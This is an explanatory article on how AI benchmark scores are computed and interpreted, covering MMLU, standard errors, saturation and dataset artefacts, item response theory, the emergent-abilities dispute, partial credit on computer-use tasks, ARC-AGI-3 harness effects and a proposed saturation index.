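# Benchmark saturation and dataset artefacts in AI capability and safety evaluation

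## What a benchmark is and how its score is read

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, companies use them to market new ones, and regulators have begun to rely on them. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. A benchmark stops being informative when nearly all models pass it or nearly all fail it. It becomes misleading when its data contain patterns that let a model score well without the ability being tested.

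### From one question to a leaderboard

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Here is an example question: if 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The answer is C, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps.

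The researchers gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, a line naming the subject, then a few solved questions of the same kind, then the new question with its four options, and finally the word "Answer:". A language model continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The researchers took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer. Here C had the highest probability, which earned GPT-3 one point; any other letter would have earned zero.

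Hendrycks and colleagues repeated this for 14,079 test questions, and the largest version of GPT-3 got 43.9% of them right. A leaderboard ranks several models by this percentage. The scores below are theirs, and the standard errors are calculated with a formula explained later.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 48.9% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 43.9% | 0.42 |
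| GPT-2 | 32.4% | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa | 27.9% | 0.38 |
| ALBERT | 27.1% | 0.37 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 26.0% | 0.37 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | |

An item is a question with its options and recorded answer. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. Here it is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Chance level is the score that blind guessing would get. With four options that is 25%, so GPT-3's 43.9% is about 19 points above chance. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that this baseline depends on the dataset. It is 50% for two equally common answers, but if nine items in ten have the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" scores 90%.

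Benchmark builders usually divide their items into splits. Researchers train a model on the training split, adjust its settings on the validation split, and publish its score on the test split. MMLU has a validation split of 1,540 questions and five solved examples per subject for use in prompts, but no large training split, which was unusual in 2020.

### How much of a score is luck

Another 14,079 questions of the same kind would have given GPT-3 a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as random draws from an endless pool of possible items and asks how far the observed score is likely to lie from the score on the whole pool. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of its accuracy is

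sqrt(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

GPT-3's score of 43.9% on the 14,079 MMLU test items has a standard error of sqrt(0.439 × 0.561 / 14,079), or about 0.42 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 43.1% to 44.7%. The same score on 100 items, the minimum for an MMLU subject, would have a standard error of 5 points and an interval from 34% to 54%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

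The same arithmetic shows whether a leaderboard ranking could be due to chance. RoBERTa scores 0.8 points above ALBERT. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, here 0.53 points, so the interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +1.8. This includes zero, so the order of the two models could be an accident of which questions the builders picked. Miller recommends a more sensitive test that compares the models item by item, because models tend to find the same items hard. If the two models' item scores had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to about +0.1 to +1.5, which excludes zero. The correlation can't be calculated from the published averages, and it may well be lower for models this close to guessing. A benchmark's discriminative power is its ability to separate models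 by more than chance variation.

The simple formula understates the standard error when items are related. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Readers often have to make such corrections themselves, if the data allow it. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks in *BetterBench* and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results.

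A small standard error also doesn't show that the items were well chosen. Benchmark items are not really drawn at random from a larger pool, as the calculation assumes. Students gathered MMLU's questions by hand from whatever free sources they could find online, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, reports that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse items from existing ones. Adding more items of the same kind shrinks the standard error but doesn't reduce any bias in how the items were selected.

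### Ranking models and claiming abilities

People use a score for two purposes that need different evidence. The first is to rank models, which requires items that distinguish between the models and testing conditions that are fair to all of them. Miller remarks that a score usually means little unless it is compared with other models' scores.

The other purpose is to claim that a model has or lacks an ability. Such a claim needs an argument connecting the items to the ability, which researchers tend to leave unstated. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, sets out the argument that doing a task well requires certain capabilities and competent speakers of a language have them, so a model that does the task well has captured part of what speakers can do. The first premise is the weak one, because people may be able to solve the task only by understanding it, while a model picks up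 statistical regularities that no person would notice or could use. *Dynabench* (2021) reports that models scoring above humans on a benchmark still fail simple challenge examples.

Claims that a model lacks an ability are no more reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues found that removing one formatting marker from the end of the input lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy on MMLU by several percentage points, even though the model and the questions were the same. A low score can therefore result from how the evaluator posed the questions, which matters a good deal when someone wants to conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous.

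Comparisons with people are also hard to interpret because they depend on which people are the baseline. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly from educated guesses. GPT-3's score of 43.9% was higher than the crowdworkers' but less than half the expert estimate.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Schlangen gives the example of a dataset of giraffe pictures with accurate captions, which would be a poor test of describing images in general, though possibly a good test of describing giraffes.

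### Saturation, artefacts, contamination and wrong keys

Discussions of "broken" benchmarks often run together four problems that have separate causes.

- Saturation is the state in which the best models score near the highest attainable value and the benchmark no longer separates them. Ott and colleagues give the example of CIFAR-10, an image-classification benchmark that reached this state while its harder sibling CIFAR-100 still had some room left.
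- A dataset artefact is a pattern in the data, left by how people made it, that predicts the right answer without the ability under test. Models did competitively on the first large dataset of questions about pictures even when researchers withheld the pictures, as Schlangen recounts in *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019).
- Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. According to *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, researchers got GPT-4 to reproduce material from XSum, a benchmark for summarising BBC news articles.
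- A wrong answer key marks a correct answer as an error. If MMLU's key gave B for the question about daps, a model that worked out 40 would lose the point.

Artefacts and contamination raise a model's score above what its ability alone would produce. Errors in the answer key usually lower a good model's score, and they prevent a model that is always right from scoring 100%. Saturation need not distort any score, since a model near the top may be that capable, but it makes the benchmark unable to distinguish between the strongest models.

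Saturation and dataset artefacts also occur together. Ott and colleagues note that many language benchmarks became saturated quickly, with some systems scoring above humans, and that later analyses often traced the high scores to artefacts that did not carry over to other data. A benchmark can thus be saturated while systems still lack the ability it was supposed to test. The best scores on a leaderboard may also level off well below the attainable maximum, because researchers have lost interest or their methods have stopped improving. This is stagnation rather than saturation, and it calls for better models or more effort, whereas a saturated benchmark calls for a new test.

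### From trained to untrained testing

Most results from before about 2020 were produced differently from the one in the GPT-3 example. A benchmark came with a large training split, and researchers trained a model on it before scoring the model on a test split that the builders had drawn from the same collection. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) describes the splits as roughly independent samples from one distribution. Schlangen compares the arrangement to a school that prepares its pupils specifically for the tests. A good result under this procedure shows that a learning algorithm can learn the task from that dataset, which is a narrower finding than that the model has the ability in general. Any artefact from the making of the data appears in both splits, so a model can learn it in training and use it to score higher on the test.

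Evaluators mostly skip the training step with current language models, which have already been pretrained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. In zero-shot testing, the model receives only the question and perhaps an instruction. In few-shot testing, the prompt also contains a few solved examples, but the model's parameters do not change.

Hendrycks and colleagues justified this change by arguing that people learn a subject mainly by reading and listening, and only a little from practice exams. They pointed out that fewer than 5,000 questions from the American multistate bar exam were available, while a legal encyclopedia ran to 164 volumes. They also trained RoBERTa on about 2,000 additional law questions, after which it scored 32.8% on MMLU's professional law items. Further pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised the score to 36.1%. Neither score is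 far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the experiment supports their doubts about practice questions more than their hopes for reading, at least in a model as small as RoBERTa.

They also argued that testing without a training split removes the worry that a model will learn artefacts from that split. A model that never trained on a benchmark's own questions cannot have learned their artefacts that way, but it can still rule out an option that looks wrong for reasons unrelated to the subject.

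Contamination also becomes a larger worry, because pretraining on internet text can include test questions and answers. In statistical theory, test sets should be kept private, but researchers put them on the public internet, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in GPT-3. A model should assign unusually high probability to text it has memorised, so memorised questions should have both high probability and high accuracy. Across the 57 subjects, however, probability and accuracy were negatively correlated, at −0.43 with no examples in the prompt and −0.56 with a few. This is only mildly reassuring at best, because averages over a whole subject can hide a small number of memorised questions. *Position* (2025), which favours testing by time-limited competitions,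 argues that a test should be treated as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model.

"Untrained" is also a matter of degree. UnifiedQA, the leader in the table above, had been trained on other question-answering datasets before it was tested on MMLU. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes selecting pretraining text to match the training splits of the benchmarks later used to test the model. This follows the rule that test items stay out of the training data, but it still prepares the model for those benchmarks.

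### The usual life of a benchmark

GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, appeared in 2018, and within a year the top models had passed its human baseline. Researchers responded in 2019 with a harder set of tasks, SuperGLUE, and about a year later the best models again performed at essentially human level. Hendrycks and colleagues, aware of this history, published MMLU in 2020 and expected it to last. Three of the four sizes of GPT-3 scored about as well as guessing on it. In time the leading models' scores on MMLU converged too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists MMLU-Pro, which has more difficult questions and controls on the order of the answers, among the benchmarks that followed.

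In the pattern Schlangen describes, one group publishes a task and a dataset, argues that the task is challenging, and supplies a first model to beat. Other groups soon beat it, the field moves on, and somebody publishes the next benchmark. Academic incentives explain much of this effort to improve scores. Many of the researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) complained that their field rewards benchmark results to the exclusion of everything else. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) studied which groups set new best scores, using about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. They found that persistent collaborations across several institutions were more likely than others to do so, and that a new best score became a turning point for many of the competing groups.

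Researchers also replace benchmarks that nobody has really solved. After models answered questions about pictures without seeing the pictures, a second group built a less biased dataset for the same task, and others later built datasets with artificial images and more complicated questions. Many other benchmarks are never solved or replaced. Of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues catalogued in language and vision, only 51% had results from three or more points in time.

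## Why a test that is too easy or too hard tells little

An item that every model answers correctly, or that every model fails, does not change the models' ranking. Item response theory (IRT), a method from the psychology of testing people, lets researchers calculate how much an item of a given difficulty helps to measure a test-taker of a given ability.

### Ability, difficulty and information

IRT estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together, from a table of who got which item right. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a version with two parameters per item to language models. The probability that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly is

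P = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. Plotted against ability, P is an S-shaped curve that passes 50% where θ equals *b*, and *a* sets how steep the curve is there. An item with a large *a* separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. When *a* is small, weak models often pass the item and strong ones often fail it. On eight safety benchmarks, the fitted values of *a* varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so items of equal difficulty can differ a good deal in usefulness.

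An item's information is how precisely an answer to it locates θ. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives it as *a*²P(1 − P), which is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of an answer. The slope, *a*P(1 − P), is the rate at which the chance of a correct answer rises with ability, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is P(1 − P).

An item carries 0.25*a*² of information about a model that has a 50% chance of passing it. This falls to 0.0475*a*² when the chance is 95% and to 0.0099*a*² when it is 99%, so it takes about 25 items at 99% to measure a model as precisely as one item at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so items that a model passes 1% of the time are just as uninformative. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that a higher discrimination (*a*) adds only modestly to the information when an item's difficulty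 is far from the model's ability.

As two models' scores approach 100%, the standard error of each score shrinks, but the gap between the scores shrinks faster, so the models become harder to tell apart. Suppose two models take 1,000 equally difficult items with *a* = 1, and their abilities are half a unit apart. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one should score about 62%, and the gap of 12 points is about 5.5 times its standard error. If the weaker model scores 99%, the stronger one should score 99.4%, and the gap is about as large as its standard error.

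Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and the total information a benchmark gives about a model is the sum of the information from each item. A benchmark on which the best models average 90% can therefore still separate them if enough of its items remain hard for them.

Multiple-choice questions make the bottom of the scale worse. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a third parameter, *c*, for the chance that even a very weak model answers correctly. The probability of a correct answer becomes *c* + (1 − *c*) times the original curve. With four options and blind guessing, *c* is 0.25. The same derivation as before then gives these values for the information, in units of *a*²:

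| Chance of solving the item without guessing | Information, free answer | Expected accuracy, four options | Information, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 25.75% | 0.0003 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 28.75% | 0.0062 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 96.25% | 0.035 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.25% | 0.0074 |

Guessing removes about a quarter of the information near the top of the score range but nearly all of it near the bottom, because a weak model's few earned points are hard to distinguish from its lucky guesses. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 26.0% on MMLU, so if it guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew the answer to about one question in 75. Models don't always guess blindly, though, and adding a parameter for guessing may not be worthwhile. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, one standard criterion for weighing fit against complexity favoured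 the extra parameter on one of the eight benchmarks, and a stricter criterion favoured it on none.

### What the theory assumes

All of this treats ability as a single number that governs a model's chances on every item. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this assumption with answers from 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. For pairs of benchmarks, they fitted an IRT model with equal discriminations twice, once with one ability shared across the pair and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They used AUC to compare how well the two versions predicted held-out answers. AUC is the probability that the IRT model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

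Modelling separate abilities instead of one improved AUC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge. For pairs of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, it improved AUC by 0.062, the most for any pairing. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for declining harmless ones that look harmful. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, so a single "safety" ability would combine two opposed tendencies. Desai and colleagues doubt that the assumption of one ability holds for every benchmark they tested.

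*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes the assumption by giving every model and item a position on a plane. A model is then more likely to answer nearby items correctly than its overall ability would predict. This allows for particular strengths and weaknesses, but requires estimating two more coordinates for every model and item.

IRT also needs many test-takers of varied ability, and there are fewer language models to test than students. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* used 29 models, so the share of models passing an item could take only 30 different values. The study checked its fitted pass rates against the same answers it had used to fit them, which is a weak test of how well the curves would predict the results of new models. If all 29 models fail an item, the data show only that its difficulty is above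 the strongest model's ability. IRT can't estimate how far above, so it can't fix a benchmark that no model passes.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A floor effect is the loss of information that occurs when nearly all models fail nearly all items. The scoring rule can cause one even when the models differ a lot. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the evaluator awards a point only if all 20 are right. If the steps are independent, the chance of a point is *p*²⁰.

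| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each requiring 20 independent steps that must all be correct. If a model's accuracy per step improved from 50% to 80%, it would go from completing no tasks to completing about one, and the evaluator would probably conclude that nothing had changed. A later improvement from 90% to 99% would look like a sudden breakthrough, because the number of completed tasks would rise from about 12 to about 82.

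This arithmetic was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. The paper collected tasks on which accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities really appear like this, tests on small models give little warning of what larger ones will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

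Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produced many of the sudden jumps in ability reported as models grew larger. Evaluators had marked GPT-3's arithmetic as correct only if every digit was right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues instead counted how many tokens of the answer would need changing, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models' accuracy, which had appeared to be zero, was low but above zero.

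The choice of metric accounts for much of the suddenness on tasks with long exact answers, but it has not been shown to account for all of it. Wei and his colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022, and pointed out that sharp rises also occur on classification tasks, which have no long answers to get entirely right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) then plotted performance against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of model size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. A smoother metric also doesn't change what a user needs, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

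### What small models can predict

Developers have a practical reason to compare models too weak to score above a test's floor. Before paying for a large training run, they often train small models on several candidate datasets and choose the dataset whose model scores best. This works only if the small models' ranking holds at the larger size. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, checked how often it does, using models each trained on one of 25 text collections. Their "decision accuracy" is the share of pairs of collections that the small and large models ranked in the same order, so guessing would get about 50%.

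Models with 150 million parameters were almost useless for predicting how models with a billion parameters would rank on mathematics. Decision accuracy was 46.0% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 51.0% on Minerva MATH. The benchmarks gave credit only for correct final answers, which models this small rarely produce.

The researchers then changed the metric to bits per byte. They took the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer and divided it by the answer's length in bytes, so a model earned some credit for giving the correct answer a higher probability. Decision accuracy rose to 76.7% on GSM8K and 90.0% on Minerva MATH. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, it rose from 68.3% to 95.3%. Exact scoring had hidden differences between the small models that persisted at the larger size.

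This evidence only partly supports Schaeffer and his colleagues in the dispute about emergence. Decision accuracy compares the small and large models on the same metric, so the result shows that probabilities at one size predict probabilities at another, but not at what size they turn into correct answers. Changing the metric didn't always improve predictions either. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the actual score of a model with 13 billion parameters, bits per byte lowered the error on about three-quarters of the benchmarks but raised it from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

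They explain these differences with two quantities, noise and signal. Noise is how much a model's score varies between the last few checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, relative to its average score. Over the final 30 checkpoints, scores of billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Neither quantity predicted decision accuracy well alone, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it. The reasoning resembles that behind item information, in that a spread of scores is useful only if it is large compared with their random variation.

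Small evaluation sets also add error. If a small model has a 3% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, its score has a standard error of 1.7 points, which is larger than a one-point benefit from better training data. More items reduce this error, but only if they are informative. Using just 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects gave a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test and improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints is simpler because it requires no new questions. Doing this for both sizes of model raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of the study's 30 benchmarks.

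### Partial credit on long computer tasks

Partial credit is the obvious remedy when models do much of a task correctly but never finish it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks in which an AI agent operates a computer, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered over several applications. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld. Pass-or-fail scoring, which the original benchmark used, would give the same zero to an agent that did nothing and one that skipped only the last verification. The new version checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 conditions per task.

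It reports two averages. In the notation of *RSIAgent* (2026), if *s* is the score on a task, from 0 to 1, the partial score is the mean of *s* over all tasks, and the binary score is the share of tasks with *s* = 1. Some of the June 2026 results were:

| Agent | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
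| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |

The top three could send several actions at once, while the other two sent one at a time.

Partial scoring helps most near the bottom. For example, it separates Sonnet 4.6 from MiniMax M3, which binary scoring can't do. Sonnet 4.6 completed nine tasks and MiniMax M3 five, a difference of 3.7 points with a standard error of about 3.3 if the results are treated as independent. Their partial scores differ by 19 points. The standard error of that difference is at most about 6, because scores between 0 and 1 vary no more than all-or-nothing scores with the same average.

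Near the top of the table, by contrast, GPT-5.5 has about the same partial score as Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the Claude models' advantage to turning partial progress into finished work. This is plausible, but even the larger gap of 7.6 points between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only 1.5 standard errors under the same assumption of independence. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial for its largest model, which puts it above Opus 4.8 on one score and below it on the other, though the binary scores differ by less than one task.

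These figures also show that the *p*²⁰ calculation is wrong to treat conditions as independent. If Opus 4.8 met each of 27 conditions independently with probability 54.8%, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million. It completed about one in five, because it meets every condition on some tasks and misses many together on others. Binary scores still hit a floor on long tasks. Every model in the published comparison had a binary score of zero on tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes, even though agents kept earning substantial partial credit.

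A weakness of partial credit is that someone has to decide which intermediate results earn points. An agent that enters the right amounts in an expense claim but never submits it may get a good partial score, even though the employee doesn't get the money. Partial scores are better for tracking progress from a low level, while binary scores more closely measure whether an agent can do the job.

### ARC-AGI-3, from floor to ceiling in six months

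ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, receives no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation included a game only if at least two people had solved it completely without having seen it before.

The foundation scores efficiency as well as success. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a completed level earns the square of the ratio between a typical successful person's number of actions and the model's. A model that needs ten times as many actions gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. The designers squared the ratio to distinguish near-human play from clearly inferior play, but squaring also compresses low scores. A model that completed only the first level of every game,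 using four times the human number of actions, would score about 0.4%.

The first results were in this range. In the foundation's revised figures of April 2026, the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, later scored 0.18%, but concluding from this that it was the weaker model would be rash. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out what the models had been doing, because scores this low show little of this.

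Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July, tested at one reasoning-effort setting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for that model on the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that pass the game's state to the model and the model's actions back to the game.

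The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between turns, a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built for managing long tasks. In Astra's case it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. The difference is mainly one of memory, and it changes the results at every level of reasoning effort:

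| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The six settings' scores span 45 points on the Standard harness but only about three on the adapter, where the benchmark barely distinguishes them. Both columns use the same games and model, so whether a benchmark is too easy depends on the testing conditions as well as on its items.

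OpenAI had complained about the conditions before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation had tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reasonable objection to reading low Standard scores as proof that a model can't learn a new game, because a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

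ARC Prize originally used no special harness for its official scores, because a harness can contain its designer's solution to the games. One handcrafted harness had raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. This criticism applies less to a general feature that keeps a model's reasoning. ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it tests them all under the same conditions. It also expects a future artificial general intelligence to succeed with that harness. It now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

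The labels matter when people compare models over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Even Standard scores are not fully comparable with each other, because the foundation changed the prompt around the beginning of June to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. The foundation did not re-test the six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.

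## How saturation is measured and how fast it comes

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best model reaches human performance, when it passes a fixed score such as 90%, or when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. A benchmark can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so the choice of definition affects how many benchmarks count as saturated and how long they appear to have lasted.

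### Human level, a fixed score or lost separation

A chart in *Dynabench* compares progress on well-known benchmarks by setting the first model's score at −1 and the human score at 0. On MMLU, with GPT-3 as the first model and the expert estimate as the human score, a model with 67% would be at about −0.5. This puts very different tasks on one scale, but the result depends on the choice of human baseline, since GPT-3 had already beaten MMLU's crowdworkers. A large test can also still separate models that have passed the human score, such as models with 92% and 97% on a test where people score 90%.

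*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) counts a score above 90% as saturation. A fixed threshold needs no human baseline, but it doesn't account for the number of test items or for errors in the answer key, which limit the highest achievable score. Krakauer also fitted growth curves to the best scores over time to estimate where they would level off. The estimate for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 92%. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 94.1% on the same benchmark (Agarwal and Jain, 2026, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*). The curve for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, levelled off at an impossible 104%. Each of these two curves was fitted to only eight to ten data points, so the estimated ceilings are very unreliable.

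Krakauer's other measure is the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time, and a benchmark saturates as this approaches zero. This measure is closer to what people want to know when they compare models, but one weak model can keep the standard deviation high even if all the leading models have the same score. The standard deviation also approaches zero on a test that every model fails.

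*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant, and better models can end the stagnation. Akhtar and Reuel's slides for the paper (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where this happened.

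### The saturation index step by step

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation, as they define it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They take the five best scores on a public leaderboard, because most of their benchmarks had results for about five to seven recent models. The formula uses only the highest score, *s*₁, and the fifth-highest, *s*₅.

They then replace the number of items, *n*, with an effective number that is much smaller:

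*n*_eff = *n*^0.5.

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the usual one for independent results, but with the effective number of items:

SE = sqrt((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/*n*_eff).

The gap between the models is divided by this error, and the index falls as the ratio grows:

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and S = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below that.

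Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The effective number of items is 100. The standard error is sqrt((0.0736 + 0.09)/100), or about 4.0 percentage points. R is 2/4.04, or 0.49, and S is about 0.78, which counts as high saturation.

With all 10,000 items in the formula, the standard error is 0.40 points and R is 4.9. S is then about 0.00000000002, so the same scores on the same benchmark indicate practically no saturation. Judged by sampling error, the two models clearly differ, as the full-*n* version indicates, because their scores are nearly five standard errors apart.

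Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n* the largest would have tiny errors and would almost automatically look unsaturated. Their choice is partly justified, because sampling is not the only source of error. Removing one formatting marker changed UnifiedQA's MMLU accuracy by several points, and adding questions would not average that away. But a measured estimate of such variation would be a better correction than a square root, because the right size for the correction has no particular connection to the number of items.

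The square root multiplies the standard error by the fourth root of *n*, which is 10 for a benchmark with 10,000 items. A benchmark is in the "high" bin when R is below about 0.60, so one of this size can be in that bin with its first and fifth models up to six ordinary standard errors apart. On any benchmark with more than about 116 items, the "high" bin can include gaps that are statistically significant at the conventional 95% level.

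### Testing the index on real benchmarks

The case studies in Akhtar and colleagues' appendix show how much this matters. The last column below repeats their calculation with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S as published | S with full *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
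| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

Under the full-*n* version, LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, moves from high saturation to very low. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, moves from very high to low, although its gap of 1.4 ordinary standard errors is not significant. The full-*n* version therefore has its own problem, caused by the bins. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, gives an S of only 0.02, so most of the "low" bin consists of benchmarks whose top five models do not differ significantly.

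Akhtar and colleagues ran the same comparison on all 60 of their benchmarks. Only 11 (18.3%) stayed in the same bin when the full *n* replaced its square root, and 48.3% did when the top three models replaced the top five. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both comparisons. Three of the five benchmarks in the table moved more than one bin, but Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the underlying signal is stable and that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring bin.

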